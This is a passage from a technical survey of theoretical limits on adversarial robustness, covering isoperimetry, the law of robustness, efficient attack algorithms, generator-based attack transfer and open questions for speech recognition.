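to the generator's average stretching, with φ again the bell-curve density. For two nearly equal halves this is about 0.4Δ. If the gap is 10 wide and contains one image in 1,000, the latent vectors behind those images have an average stretching of about 4,000. A similar bound holds for generators that only approximate the data. The steepness is therefore unavoidable for data with separated modes, whatever the architecture of the network.

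Salmona and colleagues say it is an open problem whether natural images form separated modes. They take the good performance of generators trained without labels on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, as a possible sign that faces form a single mode. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they knew of no single-pass generator that matched diffusion models without using the labels.

### Are generated images evidence about photographs?

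A generator's output can be concentrated even if its training data are not. Tam and Dunson trained generative adversarial networks on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no finite variance. The networks reproduced the centre of the distribution but none of its outliers. Similarly, networks trained on 4,096 daily returns of two stock indices generated returns that had the right correlation but were much less variable than the real ones.

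Photographs can't have outliers of this kind, because their colour values are bounded. But a generator can also miss a small group of photographs. If that group contains 1% of photographs and is far from the rest, a classifier could be wrong on only that group and have no errors near any other photograph. So even if the generated images were highly concentrated, applying the impossibility theorems to them would not limit how robust a classifier with a 1% error rate could be on real photographs.

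Direct comparisons between images and Gaussian data give mixed results. Ghane and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images from a diffusion model and found nearly the same test accuracy as on a Gaussian mixture with matching means and covariances. They also cite earlier experiments in which such a mixture predicted the errors of logistic regression well for images from a generative adversarial network, but not for real CIFAR-10 photographs. At least for that task, the generated images behaved more like Gaussian data than the real ones did.

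### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke used isoperimetry to derive a different kind of limit, which depends on a network's size. Fitting N labels normally requires about N parameters, but neural networks often have many more. Bubeck and Sellke proved that the fitted function can't be smooth without the extra parameters.

Their theorem considers N training examples whose inputs satisfy c-isoperimetry with c of order 1, which for a Gaussian with equal spread means a typical norm of about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain random noise with average variance v. The functions belong to a family with p parameters, which may not be extremely large and whose small changes have only a small effect on the function. With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at least η below v has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

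(η/√v) · √(Nn/p),

up to logarithmic factors. For fixed noise, a smooth fit therefore needs about Nn parameters, n times as many as a fit that may be arbitrarily steep.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of −1 and 1. If a function f has Lipschitz constant L, the inputs where f = −1 are at least 2/L away from those where f = 1. By isoperimetry, one of these two sets has probability at most about exp(−n/L²). If both labels are common, the chance that f fits all N examples is then at most about exp(−Nn/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly exp(p) functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − Nn/L²). A fit is therefore very unlikely unless L is at least of order √(Nn/p).

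The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump around each training input, with its height set by the label. This takes N(n + 1) parameters and gives a Lipschitz constant of order 1. The law therefore allows robust classifiers, provided they are large. Also, a large Lipschitz constant means only that a function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any typical input.

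The limit on parameter size is necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that two-layer networks with common activation functions obey the law up to a logarithmic factor, whatever their weights. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have extended the law from squared error to the losses commonly used for classifiers.

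### How many parameters would photographs require?

Bubeck and Sellke argue that isoperimetry is a broad assumption. It holds for a Gaussian plus a small independent disturbance, and for surfaces that curve like a sphere in every direction, where the relevant dimension is that of the surface rather than the number of pixels. Their law also holds for mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, so photographs may form separate groups as long as each group is concentrated. The law extends to mixtures because label noise still forces a function to fit conflicting labels within each group. The number of groups must be much smaller than the number of data points, N, because any data set can be described as a mixture of N single points.

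They then compared the law with other researchers' experiments, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The table gives the number of parameters the law would require under different assumptions about the dimension. Published estimates of the dimension are slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures N | 6 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
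| N times the number of colour values | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Bubeck and Sellke's estimate | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| N times the published dimension | about 6 × 10⁵ | about 6 × 10⁸ |
| Robustly trained networks at the time | 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

On MNIST, the accuracy of networks under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. This result is closer to Bubeck and Sellke's estimate than to the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed a dimension about a hundredth of the number of colour values, and suggested that there might be no robust networks yet because existing ones were about 100 times too small.

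That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. With the published value of 40, the networks of the time were already about large enough. Bubeck and Sellke doubted that the published values were right for their purpose, because a surface with a smaller radius behaves as if it had a higher dimension. But the measured variances of generated images suggest a low value. When the constant c is included, the law depends on n/c instead of n. If images are scaled to a typical distance of 1 from the mean of their class, n/c is at most four times the effective rank, or about 40. It could be higher only if each class is a mixture of much tighter groups.

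The comparison has other gaps, which Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge. The law concerns training error and ℓ2 distance, but the MNIST experiments measured accuracy on new pictures under ℓ∞ attacks. The law also requires noisy labels, and real data sets have only a little label noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most widely used data sets are wrong.

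### Laws with weaker assumptions

Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Their proof uses the inequality that holds for every bounded distribution, with c = nD². Putting this c into the law cancels the dimension and leaves a lower bound of order √(N/p) on the Lipschitz constant. They concluded that about N parameters might be enough for a smooth fit, and noted that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. Those networks have 20 parameters per picture, whereas the original law would require 3,072 if every colour value counted as a dimension.

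von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, explain why a law without assumptions about the data has little content. A family with far fewer than N parameters almost certainly can't fit random labels, however steep its functions are. With more than N parameters, √(N/p) is below 1. But in a ball of radius 1, any function that reaches both −1 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 anyway. Wu and colleagues' first bound is therefore better understood as a sign of how much the original law owes to isoperimetry than as a limit for photographs.

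They also proved a bound that holds for any number of parameters. When a bounded n-dimensional space contains enough inputs, some with conflicting labels must be close together, so a model that fits the labels needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order N^(1/n), where N is the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, and 50,000^(1/3,072) is about 1.004, so this bound has no practical effect.

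Distributions with exponential concentration fall between these cases, since large deviations are rare but less rare than under a Gaussian. Bubeck and Sellke noted that a Poincaré inequality, which bounds a function's variance in terms of its average squared slope, would give a weaker law with a Lipschitz constant of order N√n/p. A smooth fit would then need about N√n parameters, or 1.7 million for MNIST. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proved that exponential concentration gives the full law if the family's complexity (roughly its number of parameters) is at most 61N. Above that, the bound weakens by a factor consistent with N√n/p, and for some distributions this loss is unavoidable. Peter mainly applies the result to log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and so do not include well-separated groups of images.

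### Average distance to the decision boundary

A Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier, whose answer jumps from one label to another. von Berg and colleagues replaced it with class stability S, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Suppose that a finite family contains exp(p) classifiers, with p at least N, and that even the best of them has a true error rate of at least η. Under c-isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the classes, every classifier whose training error is at least η below that best rate has

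S < max{(3K/η) · √(cp/(Nn)), √((8c/n) · ln(6K/η))},

where K is a universal constant. A classifier that fits noisy labels and keeps most inputs far from its decision boundary therefore has to come from a large family. For networks with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues proved a similar result using the gap between the scores of the top two labels.

They tested the pattern on networks of different widths, trained until they labelled at least 99% of the training pictures correctly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance an attack had to move a picture to change its label grew with network width, then levelled off. Test accuracy followed a similar curve, though the fully connected networks reached only about 50% on CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with the law but are only weak evidence that pictures are isoperimetric, because wider networks could be more stable for many other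 reasons.

von Berg and colleagues also tried to test isoperimetry itself. They trained networks on Gaussian data in 784 dimensions and increased the variance σ², which raises c in proportion to σ²n. While c was of order 1, stability rose with width and levelled off, as it had for pictures. At larger values the pattern broke down, and the widest networks became less stable. von Berg and colleagues concluded that the benefit of size depends on the isoperimetric scale, but that confirming this would take more widths and more complex data.

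A simpler explanation is that the scale of the inputs affected training. Multiplying every input by a constant multiplies S and √c by the same constant, so the law allows the same stability relative to input size at every variance. But gradient descent with fixed settings behaves differently at different scales, and networks often train poorly on inputs that are too large. A better test would keep the typical norm fixed and concentrate the variance in fewer directions, as in the table of Gaussians with different values of k.

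## Could a smooth generator turn the theorems into working attacks?

An isoperimetric inequality can prove that most inputs have an error nearby, but it doesn't show an attacker how to find one, so a classifier might still be safe if its errors are too hard to compute. Computational concentration would rule this out. A distribution has this property if a polynomial-time algorithm can move almost every input to a nearby point in any set of non-negligible probability. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved the first result of this kind, for inputs with independent coordinates under Hamming distance. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, but the latent coordinates of a generator are, so an attacker could search for an error among latent vectors and generate the corresponding image.

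### Why a nearby error can be hard to find

The algorithms in these proofs treat the classifier as a black box. They can only draw random inputs and check whether a given input belongs to the error region. The task resembles nearest-neighbour search, which finds the entry in a stored list that is closest to a given input. But Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that an error region can be far too large to store, so the algorithm has to find its points by testing inputs.

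Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits, and a classifier errs on every input that agrees with some secret string in at least half of the positions. Suppose one input agrees with the secret string in 4,950 positions. Flipping any 50 of the 5,050 bits that disagree would produce an error, but an attacker doesn't know which bits disagree. If the attacker flips 50 bits at random, the chance that all of them disagreed with the secret string is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Flipping 500 random bits produces an error about 2% of the time, but it takes ten times as many changes as necessary.

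Etesami and colleagues used secret strings like this one to prove a lower bound for non-adaptive search, in which the attacker chooses all the queries in advance. Suppose the attacker may make any polynomial number of queries, all within distance n^(1−c) of the original input for some constant c > 0. Then for some error regions of probability one half, the attacker can't succeed on noticeably more than half of all inputs. Half of the inputs are already errors, so the search barely helps.

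The same bound covers an attacker who uses earlier answers to choose each query but asks only about inputs within the permitted distance. Every answer is "no" until the search succeeds, so the attacker could have listed every query in advance by assuming each answer would be "no". An efficient attack of this type must therefore ask about inputs outside the permitted distance.

In the example, an attacker can learn the secret string from distant inputs. The attacker sets the first bit to 0, fills in the other 9,999 bits at random and counts how often the result is an error, then does the same with the first bit set to 1. Errors are about 0.8 percentage points more common when the first bit matches the secret string, and about 70,000 random inputs for each value are enough to detect the difference.

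This limit applies only to attackers who receive yes-or-no answers. A gradient attack uses the slope of a network's scores, which can show the right direction without any distant queries.

### Fixing one coordinate at a time

The attack by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody goes through the coordinates in order. At each point, it estimates the probability p of ending up in the error region if the coordinates fixed so far stay as they are and the rest are random. It estimates p by completing the input at random many times and counting the errors. The value of p starts at the error rate α and ends at either 1 or 0, because by then no random coordinates are left.

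The method comes from cryptography. In a coin-tossing protocol, n parties each send a message, and the messages together determine a coin flip. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz studied how an attacker can nearly fix the result by corrupting about √n of the parties. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted one of their attacks so that it runs in polynomial time and always pushes the result in the direction the attacker wants.

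At each coordinate, the 2018 attack looks for the value that gives the highest p. It uses this value if doing so would raise p by at least some threshold τ, or if the original value would lower p by at least τ. Otherwise it keeps the original value. The coordinates it leaves alone move p up and down by less than τ each, and these movements add up to about τ√n. The threshold has to be well below α/√n, or these random movements could take p to zero. But p can't rise above 1, so with steps of about τ the attack may need around 1/τ changes. If δ is the probability of failure, the average number of changes is at most

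(2/α) · √(n · ln(2/δ)).

The factor 1/α makes this bound useless for an accurate classifier. With α and δ both 1%, it allows about 25,500 changes to a picture with 3,072 colour values. At these settings, the bound exceeds the number of coordinates, n, until n reaches about 212,000. For a classifier that is wrong half the time, the bound is 510 changes for the same picture.

Etesami and colleagues removed the problem by using ratios instead of differences. Their algorithm changes a coordinate if the best value would multiply p by at least e^θ, for a small θ, or if keeping the original value would divide p by at least that much.

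For example, suppose there are four random bits and the classifier errs when at least three are 1, so p starts at 5/16, or 31%. The original input is 0100, and the threshold is a factor of 2.

| Bit | Original value | p if the bit is 0 | p if the bit is 1 | Decision | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 12.5% | 50% | Change to 1, because 0 would cut p by more than half | 50% |
| Second | 1 | 25% | 75% | Keep | 75% |
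| Third | 0 | 50% | 100% | Keep, because 0 cuts p by only a third | 50% |
| Fourth | 0 | 0% | 100% | Change to 1, because 1 doubles p | 100% |

The result is 1101, an error two changes away from the original. No error is closer, since the original contains a single 1.

Suppose that only 1111 is an error, so p starts at 6.25%. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the 2018 rule would keep the first 0, because either value of that bit moves p by only 6.25 points. After that, p is zero and the attack cannot succeed. The ratio rule changes the bit, because a 1 doubles p. It never lets p fall to zero, because that would be an infinitely large reduction, so with exact values of p it always ends in the error region.

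To count the changes, Etesami and colleagues follow ln p, which rises from ln α to 0 during the attack. At each coordinate, the average gain in ln p is at least θ times the probability of a change, minus θ²/2 for the drift of unchanged coordinates. Adding this up over all n coordinates gives

θ · (average number of changes) − nθ²/2 ≤ ln(1/α).

The choice θ = √(2 ln(1/α)/n) then limits the average number of changes to √(2n · ln(1/α)).

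In practice the attacker has only estimates of p, and random completions can't measure a very small p reliably. The full algorithm gives up if p falls too far below α, and the proof shows that this rarely happens. The final theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm reaches the error region after at most

O(√(n · ln(1/(αδ))))

changes, in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/δ. Apart from the constant, this is the same number of changes as in Talagrand's existence theorem. The table compares the bounds for an error rate of 1% and a success rate of 99%. The figures for the 2019 attack assume exact values of p.

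| Upper bound on changed coordinates | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a nearby error (Talagrand) | 168 | 1,177 |
| 2018 attack, average | 25,500 (more than n) | 178,600 (more than n) |
| 2019 attack, average | 168 | 1,177 |
| 2019 attack, 99% of inputs | 336 | 2,355 |

The 2019 theorem also holds when changes to some coordinates count more than changes to others, as long as the squared weights average 1. An attacker could use these weights to avoid the parts of a picture where people notice changes most easily.

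### Polynomial time is not the same as practical

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody bound the running time of their attack by a multiple of n¹²/(αδ)⁵. At n = 3,072, n¹² is about 10⁴², and if α and δ are both 1%, dividing by (αδ)⁵ multiplies that by 10²⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ years to perform 10⁴² operations, even without the factor of 10²⁰.

These are generous upper limits, and the ratio rule should need far less. For α = 1% and n = 3,072, it has to detect when a colour value changes p by about 5.6%, for example from 1% to 1.056%. Estimating p with a standard error of a third of that difference takes around 300,000 random completions. Repeating this for all 256 possible values of each of the 3,072 coordinates would take roughly 2 × 10¹¹ queries per picture. By comparison, Ford and colleagues used a 200-step gradient attack on each noisy picture.

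Under the error-region definition, the queries also require true labels, because each one checks whether the classifier is wrong about a particular input. If the coordinates are independent colour values, most of these inputs are pictures of static. The attack doesn't need true labels if it aims only to change the classifier's answer, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their result extends to this definition of a successful attack.

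Both attacks also work on training sets, so they provide an algorithm for finding the replacement training examples that Mahloujifar and colleagues proved exist. The attacker can choose the replacements while the examples are still arriving. This result does apply to photographs, because it needs no assumption about pixels.

But each query now requires completing the training set at random and training a new model on it. By the same calculation as before, a single estimate of p would take about 5 million training runs for 50,000 examples and an initial chance of 1%.

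### Moving an attack from one space to another

Etesami and colleagues also gave a general way to transfer an attack from a space in which an efficient one exists to another space. In the version that matters for images, the first space contains latent vectors and the second contains images. The transfer needs two efficient maps, an encoder from images to latent vectors and a generator g from latent vectors to images, with three properties:

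- The two maps nearly preserve the distributions. Encoded images look like random latent vectors, and generated images look like real ones, each up to a statistical distance of s. This means that no event differs in probability by more than s between the two distributions.
- The generator has Lipschitz constant L.
- Encoding an image and generating it again gives an image within distance b of the original.

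The transferred attack encodes the image x as a latent vector z. It targets the set of latent vectors that g maps to errors. This set has probability at least α − s, so the attack on latent vectors can find a point z′ in it within some distance k of z. The transferred attack then outputs g(z′). The image g(z) is within b of x, and g(z′) is within Lk of g(z), so g(z′) is within Lk + b of x. The probability of failure rises by at most s.

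This description assumes that g always produces the same image from the same latent vector. If the generator adds its own randomness, the target set in the published proof is the latent vectors that produce an error at least half the time. There may be no such vectors if errors are rare and evenly spread, so the threshold has to be lower, around half the error rate.

The method was first applied to Gaussian inputs under the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. The encoder replaces each of the n Gaussian numbers with n bits, with more 1s for larger numbers. This works because the number of 1s among many random bits approximately follows a bell curve. The Hamming attack flips about n of the resulting n² independent bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each flip moves a Gaussian number by about 1/√n, so the total ℓ1 change is about √n.

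The generator theorems use the ℓ2 distance, for which Etesami and colleagues had only a partial result. They applied the Hamming attack directly to the Gaussian numbers. The attack changes about √n of them, each by at most about √(ln n), because a Gaussian draw is rarely larger than that. The ℓ2 size of the whole change is about n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. They also derived a similar result for the sphere by giving each point a random length, which turns it into a Gaussian vector.

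The existence theorem is much stronger because its distance doesn't depend on n. For an error rate of 1% and a success rate of 99%, that distance is 4.65, whereas n^(1/4) is 7.4 at n = 3,072 and 19.7 at n = 150,528, before any logarithmic factors.

Beigi, Etesami and colleagues closed this gap in *New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces* (2025) with an algorithm that moves most Gaussian inputs into any set of probability α by a distance of O(√ln(1/α)). It runs in time polynomial in n/α and needs only yes-or-no answers about the set. They obtained corresponding results for the cube and the sphere through reductions.

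The new algorithm also works through the coordinates in order, but it has no threshold. To choose the i-th coordinate of the output, it draws k − 1 fresh Gaussian numbers and puts them in a list with the original i-th coordinate. It then draws k random errors that begin with the i − 1 coordinates already chosen, and lists their i-th coordinates. It sorts both lists. If the original coordinate is the third smallest in its list, the new coordinate is the third smallest value in the other list.

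In this way each coordinate keeps its rank and usually moves only a little, and the finished output is a random point in the error region. As k grows, the mean squared distance approaches a limit of at most 2 ln(1/α). Beigi and colleagues derived this bound from an inequality by Talagrand, the Gaussian case of the transportation-cost inequality that Dohmatob used. For an error rate of 1%, the bound is 9.2, or a root-mean-square distance of 3.03.

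The attacker can draw each required error by completing the input at random until an error appears. Some beginnings make errors very rare, but the algorithm seldom reaches them, and each draw takes 1/α attempts on average. With 100 latent numbers, k = 1,000 and an error rate α of 1%, the whole attack takes about 10 million queries.

### Would the reduction work for photographs?

A polynomial-time attack exists for Gaussian latent vectors under the ℓ2 distance, which completes the latent half of the argument. Etesami and colleagues proved the transfer for any pair of spaces that meets the conditions. Applying it to photographs requires assuming that real data satisfy every condition on the encoder and the generator.

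The requirement that generated images be statistically close to photographs is extremely hard to meet. A generator with 100 latent numbers can produce only a 100-dimensional surface of images, and practically no photograph lies exactly on that surface. The statistical distance s is therefore close to 1, even if every generated image looks real. So a classifier could be right about all generated images and wrong about 1% of photographs, and a search over latent vectors would never find an error.

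Reconstruction must also be very accurate. Keeping b below 0.5, the usual ℓ2 attack size on CIFAR-10, requires the root-mean-square difference between the reconstructed and original images to be at most 2.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

A flow would meet several of the conditions. It carries each latent vector along a continuous path to an image, and the encoder follows the path backwards, so reconstruction is exact. If the flow also reproduces the distribution of photographs exactly, s is zero. *Lipschitz Transport Maps via the Föllmer Flow* (2023) constructs a flow from a standard Gaussian to any distribution that satisfies certain regularity assumptions, and obtains Lipschitz maps for several classes of distributions. No one knows whether photographs belong to such a class. Even if they do, L may be very large, as Salmona and colleagues showed for clusters that are far apart.

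| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Efficient search among Gaussian latent vectors under ℓ2 | Proved by Beigi and colleagues |
| Transfer to another space that meets the conditions | Proved by Etesami and colleagues |
| Generator with a small Lipschitz constant | Proved for some regular distributions; an assumption for photographs |
| Encoded photographs that look like Gaussian draws | An assumption |
| Generated images statistically close to photographs | An assumption, and implausible if the generator has fewer latent numbers than the picture has colour values |
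| Accurate reconstruction | An assumption that one can test on any given encoder |

The prediction-change definition makes the task easier, because generated images no longer have to match photographs so closely. The attacker first encodes a photograph and generates it again. If the classifier gives the reconstruction a different label, the attacker has succeeded with a change of at most b. If not, the attacker searches for a nearby latent vector whose image gets another label. Such vectors are common as long as the classifier assigns several labels to generated images. The argument still works only if encoded photographs look like Gaussian draws.

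For ten equally common labels, Talagrand's inequality implies a mean squared latent step of at most about 2.1, or a root-mean-square step of at most about 1.45. With 100 latent numbers and k = 1,000, the attack needs at most about a million queries on average. A modern computer could easily handle that many, so running time is no longer the obstacle it was in 2018.

The resulting change to the picture may still be too large. A latent vector with 100 numbers typically has a norm of about 10, so a step of 1.45 is 14.5% of that. For the CIFAR-10 generator that Fawzi and colleagues tested, the limit on robustness, relative to the typical norm, was about six times as large in image space as in latent space. If the same ratio holds for longer steps, the picture could change by about 90% of its norm under the guarantee. The actual change may be much smaller, because the generator stretches few latent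 steps as much as the worst one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### What a generator adds in practice

Ordinary gradient attacks don't need such a guarantee and already find much smaller changes. With these attacks, Fawzi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.2% of the norm for a quarter of the CIFAR-10-like images, even for the adversarially trained network.

An attack that uses only yes-or-no answers has an advantage over a gradient attack when a defence makes a network's gradients useless without removing its errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed in 2018 that some defences do this. Such defences can't stop the algorithm of Beigi and colleagues, which never uses gradients. Where the conditions hold, a defender therefore can't rely on errors being hard to find, even if a gradient attack can't find them.

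A generator can also supply the true labels that the error-region definition requires. If each class has its own generator, as in the experiments of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, every image from the cat generator counts as a cat. The attacker can then check millions of images for errors without needing a person to label them. But the guaranteed distance is again too large to be useful. With estimated Lipschitz constants of about 8 to 10 for digits, the root-mean-square latent distance of 3.03 for a 1% error rate becomes an image distance of 24 to 30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an all-black digit image and an all-white one are only 28 apart.

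A generator's more distinctive use is to change what a picture shows. Fawzi and colleagues describe latent vectors as breaking an image down into meaningful factors, such as the lighting or an object's features. A small latent step could dim the light or alter a shape, which may move the image a large ℓ2 distance and still leave it realistic. Their limit on latent steps holds for any generator, smooth or not, because it doesn't depend on distances between images.

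A latent step may also change the correct label, and then the classifier is right to change its answer. An attacker looking for errors has to exclude these cases, and few errors may remain. Kindermans and Staats found this when they attacked a network that classified drawn curves.

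## What is known about speech?

A literature search found no measurement of concentration, isoperimetry or intrinsic robustness for speech or other audio. The estimates that Zhang and Evans reviewed in 2021 all come from images, although Mahloujifar and colleagues designed their method for any distribution that can be sampled. Research relevant to speech offers only calculations with artificial signals and indirect evidence from studies of how people speak and from attacks on speech recognisers.

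### Ten seconds of Gaussian noise

A digital recording is a list of air pressure readings. Speech recognisers usually work with 16,000 readings a second, so ten seconds of sound has n = 160,000 readings. Suppose the readings were independent Gaussian draws with equal spread, and a recogniser failed on 1% of recordings. Then 99% of recordings would lie within 4.65 standard deviations of one that the recogniser gets wrong. A recording's typical norm would be √160,000 = 400 standard deviations, so that distance is about 1.2% of the norm.

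Engineers express such ratios as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

20 · log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖) = 20 · log₁₀(400/4.65) ≈ 39 dB,

where x is the recording and δ the change. *TransferBreaker* requires a ratio of at least 27 dB to keep its noise nearly imperceptible. At 39 dB the norm of the noise would be about a quarter as large as at 27 dB. If speech behaved like Gaussian noise, nearly every recording would therefore have an adversarial example that is hard to hear.

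### How speech differs from noise

Speech has most of its energy at low frequencies, and vowels repeat almost exactly with each vibration of the vocal folds, so neighbouring readings are strongly correlated. For a Gaussian signal with uneven variance, the effective rank replaces n. If the strongest frequency has 100 times the average power, the effective rank of a ten-second recording is 1,600, and the guaranteed change rises to 11.6% of the norm.

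Silence matters less if it always falls in the same places, because when half of the readings are zero, the other half still behave like 80,000 independent draws.

| Gaussian recording | Effective rank | Change that reaches 99%, as a share of the norm | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, independent readings | 160,000 | 1.2% | 39 dB |
| 1 second, independent readings | 16,000 | 3.7% | 29 dB |
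| 10 seconds, half of it silent | 80,000 | 1.6% | 36 dB |
| 10 seconds, one frequency with 100 times the average power | 1,600 | 11.6% | 19 dB |

Differences between recordings can weaken the guarantee much more. Suppose loudness varies from one recording to the next with a standard deviation of 5 dB, and a recogniser fails on exactly the loudest 1%. A recording of median loudness is 11.6 dB below that group, so an attacker has to add a signal with 2.8 times the recording's norm to make the recogniser fail. Setting all recordings to the same volume removes this source of variation, but speakers, rooms and microphones also differ.

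Speech also involves few independent movements. *Degrees of freedom of tongue movements in speech* (2007) notes that speaking requires control of more than thirty muscles. Yet most of the studies it reviews, which cover four languages, found that two kinds of movement account for over 90% of the variation in tongue shape. *A low-dimensional dynamical basis for tongue shape control* (2026) cites similar results from sensors attached to the tongue and from three-dimensional measurements of its surface.

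*Self-supervised speech unit discovery from articulatory and acoustic features using VQ-VAE* (2022) describes the positions of the jaw, lips, tongue and soft palate with seven numbers. At 100 measurements a second, that makes 7,000 numbers for ten seconds of speech, compared with 160,000 pressure readings in the audio. The seven numbers leave out the vibration of the vocal folds, the room and the microphone, so they can't reproduce a recording exactly. *Speech Recognition Front End Without Information Loss* (2013) tested whether the waveforms of individual speech sounds can also be described with few numbers. Methods that allow for curved surfaces gave much lower dimensions than principal components did, although some of the techniques seemed to have too few examples.

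If speech had only a small number of dimensions, it would be localised, like photographs, and a theorem that needs a bounded density would be uninformative. Speech might still not be concentrated, because a small change in the voice can move the waveform a long way. For example, if a steady one-second tone is raised from 200 Hz to 201 Hz, the new wave drifts out of step with the original and back again. The ℓ2 distance between the two waves is 1.4 times the norm of either, though most listeners would barely notice the difference.

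The theorems also assume inputs of a fixed length and a clear distinction between right and wrong answers. Recordings have different lengths, and a recogniser produces a transcript that can be partly right. Suppose it gets each word wrong with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Before any attack, its error rate on 25-word recordings is 72% if a single wrong word counts as an error, but about 4 in 100 billion if at least 13 words have to be wrong.

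Under the Gaussian model, the choice of definition makes surprisingly little difference. Even with the stricter definition, a change of at most 2.2% of the norm, or 33 dB below the recording, would cause an error in 99% of recordings. An attacker might instead want the recogniser to output one particular sentence, which it does for only one random recording in 10⁵⁰. Achieving this for the same share of recordings would take a change of up to 4.3% of the norm, or 27 dB below the recording. Nobody can do this calculation for real speech without knowing how concentrated the recordings are.

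### What a measurement would take

The simplest way to get inputs of equal length is to cut recordings into clips. One hundred hours of speech give 36,000 ten-second clips, which is less than a quarter of the 160,000 dimensions in each clip. One-second clips would give 360,000 examples with 16,000 dimensions each, but many would come from the same speakers, and many would start or end in the middle of a word.

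Researchers can still measure concentration with a limited number of clips by proposing a region, expanding it and counting how many new clips fall inside. If 5% of 10,000 independent test clips fell inside, the standard error of that share would be about 0.2 percentage points. As with images, the result would be an upper bound on the concentration function, and its tightness would depend on the region chosen.

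The half-spaces that worked well for Prescott, Zhang and Evans on images may be a poor choice for waveforms. A half-space can separate bright images from dark ones because brightness is a sum of colour values, but it can't separate loud recordings from quiet ones, because reversing the sign of every pressure reading leaves the loudness unchanged. The region outside a large ball would separate them better. Another option is to describe each clip by the logarithm of its energy at each frequency and moment, so that changing the volume adds the same amount to every value.

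The hardest part of applying the impossibility results to speech is choosing a measure of distance that reflects what people hear. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid adversarial noise using auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in pitch or time. Listeners in their study could hardly hear the noise, yet the speech recognizer transcribed the attacker's chosen sentence every time.

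A distance based on masking would have to change with the recording, because noise that a shout would drown out is obvious during a whisper. The isoperimetric inequalities for Gaussians, spheres and cubes use the same distance everywhere, so they wouldn't apply directly. Researchers could still count the clips that are in a given region or could be moved into it by an inaudible change, but they would have to search for such a change separately for each clip.

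### Editing speech as it is produced

The attack that fixes one coordinate at a time needs independent coordinates, which speech lacks. However, Etesami and colleagues also proved a version for random processes, sequences in which each value can depend on all earlier ones. After the process draws each value, the attacker either keeps it or replaces it with another value that could have occurred at that point. The next draw takes any replacement into account.

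The bound on the number of replacements is the same as for independent values. For 160,000 readings and an error rate of 1%, an attacker who knows the exact probabilities needs to replace at most 1,214 readings on average, less than 1% of the recording.

The theorem describes an attack on a sequence as it is being produced, not on a finished recording, although it seems to suit speech. Suppose a sequence consists of n copies of one coin flip. An attacker who changes the first value during production needs to make only one replacement, because all later values follow the new one. In a finished sequence, the attacker would have to change all n values. Etesami and colleagues point out that the values drawn by the process can be treated as an original, which the attacker then edits, only if they are independent.

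The theorem applies to an attacker who intervenes while speech is still being generated, for example by replacing some of a speech generator's choices before it continues. This may change both the rest of the utterance and the correct transcript.

The weight given to each changed reading may also depend on the values that came before it. Changes just after a loud sound, when people are less likely to hear them, could therefore be given a low weight. But the weight still would not depend on the size of the change, which makes this a poor measure of what people hear.

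One can also turn the process into a generator that chooses each value using an independent random number. The attacker then edits these random numbers, and each edit can affect the rest of the recording. The generator's smoothness determines how much the recording changes.

### Are speech generators smooth?

Many speech generators rely on a neural codec, a network that compresses sound and reconstructs it. An encoder turns the waveform into a series of vectors. The codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, then repeats this with the remaining error, using a new list each time. A decoder turns the result back into sound. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) explains that the output of the replacement step stays constant as its input changes, then jumps when a different entry becomes the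 nearest.

A codec with such lists is therefore not strictly smooth, though the jumps in the sound may be small if the lists are fine enough. The jumps can be much larger in generators such as VALL-E, which *SLD-L2S* (2026) describes as predicting the codec's entries one after another. If the generator picks each entry at random, a tiny change in a random number can select a different entry, and all later entries may change too. *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023) reports that badly predicted entries can make the speech skip words, repeat them or collapse.

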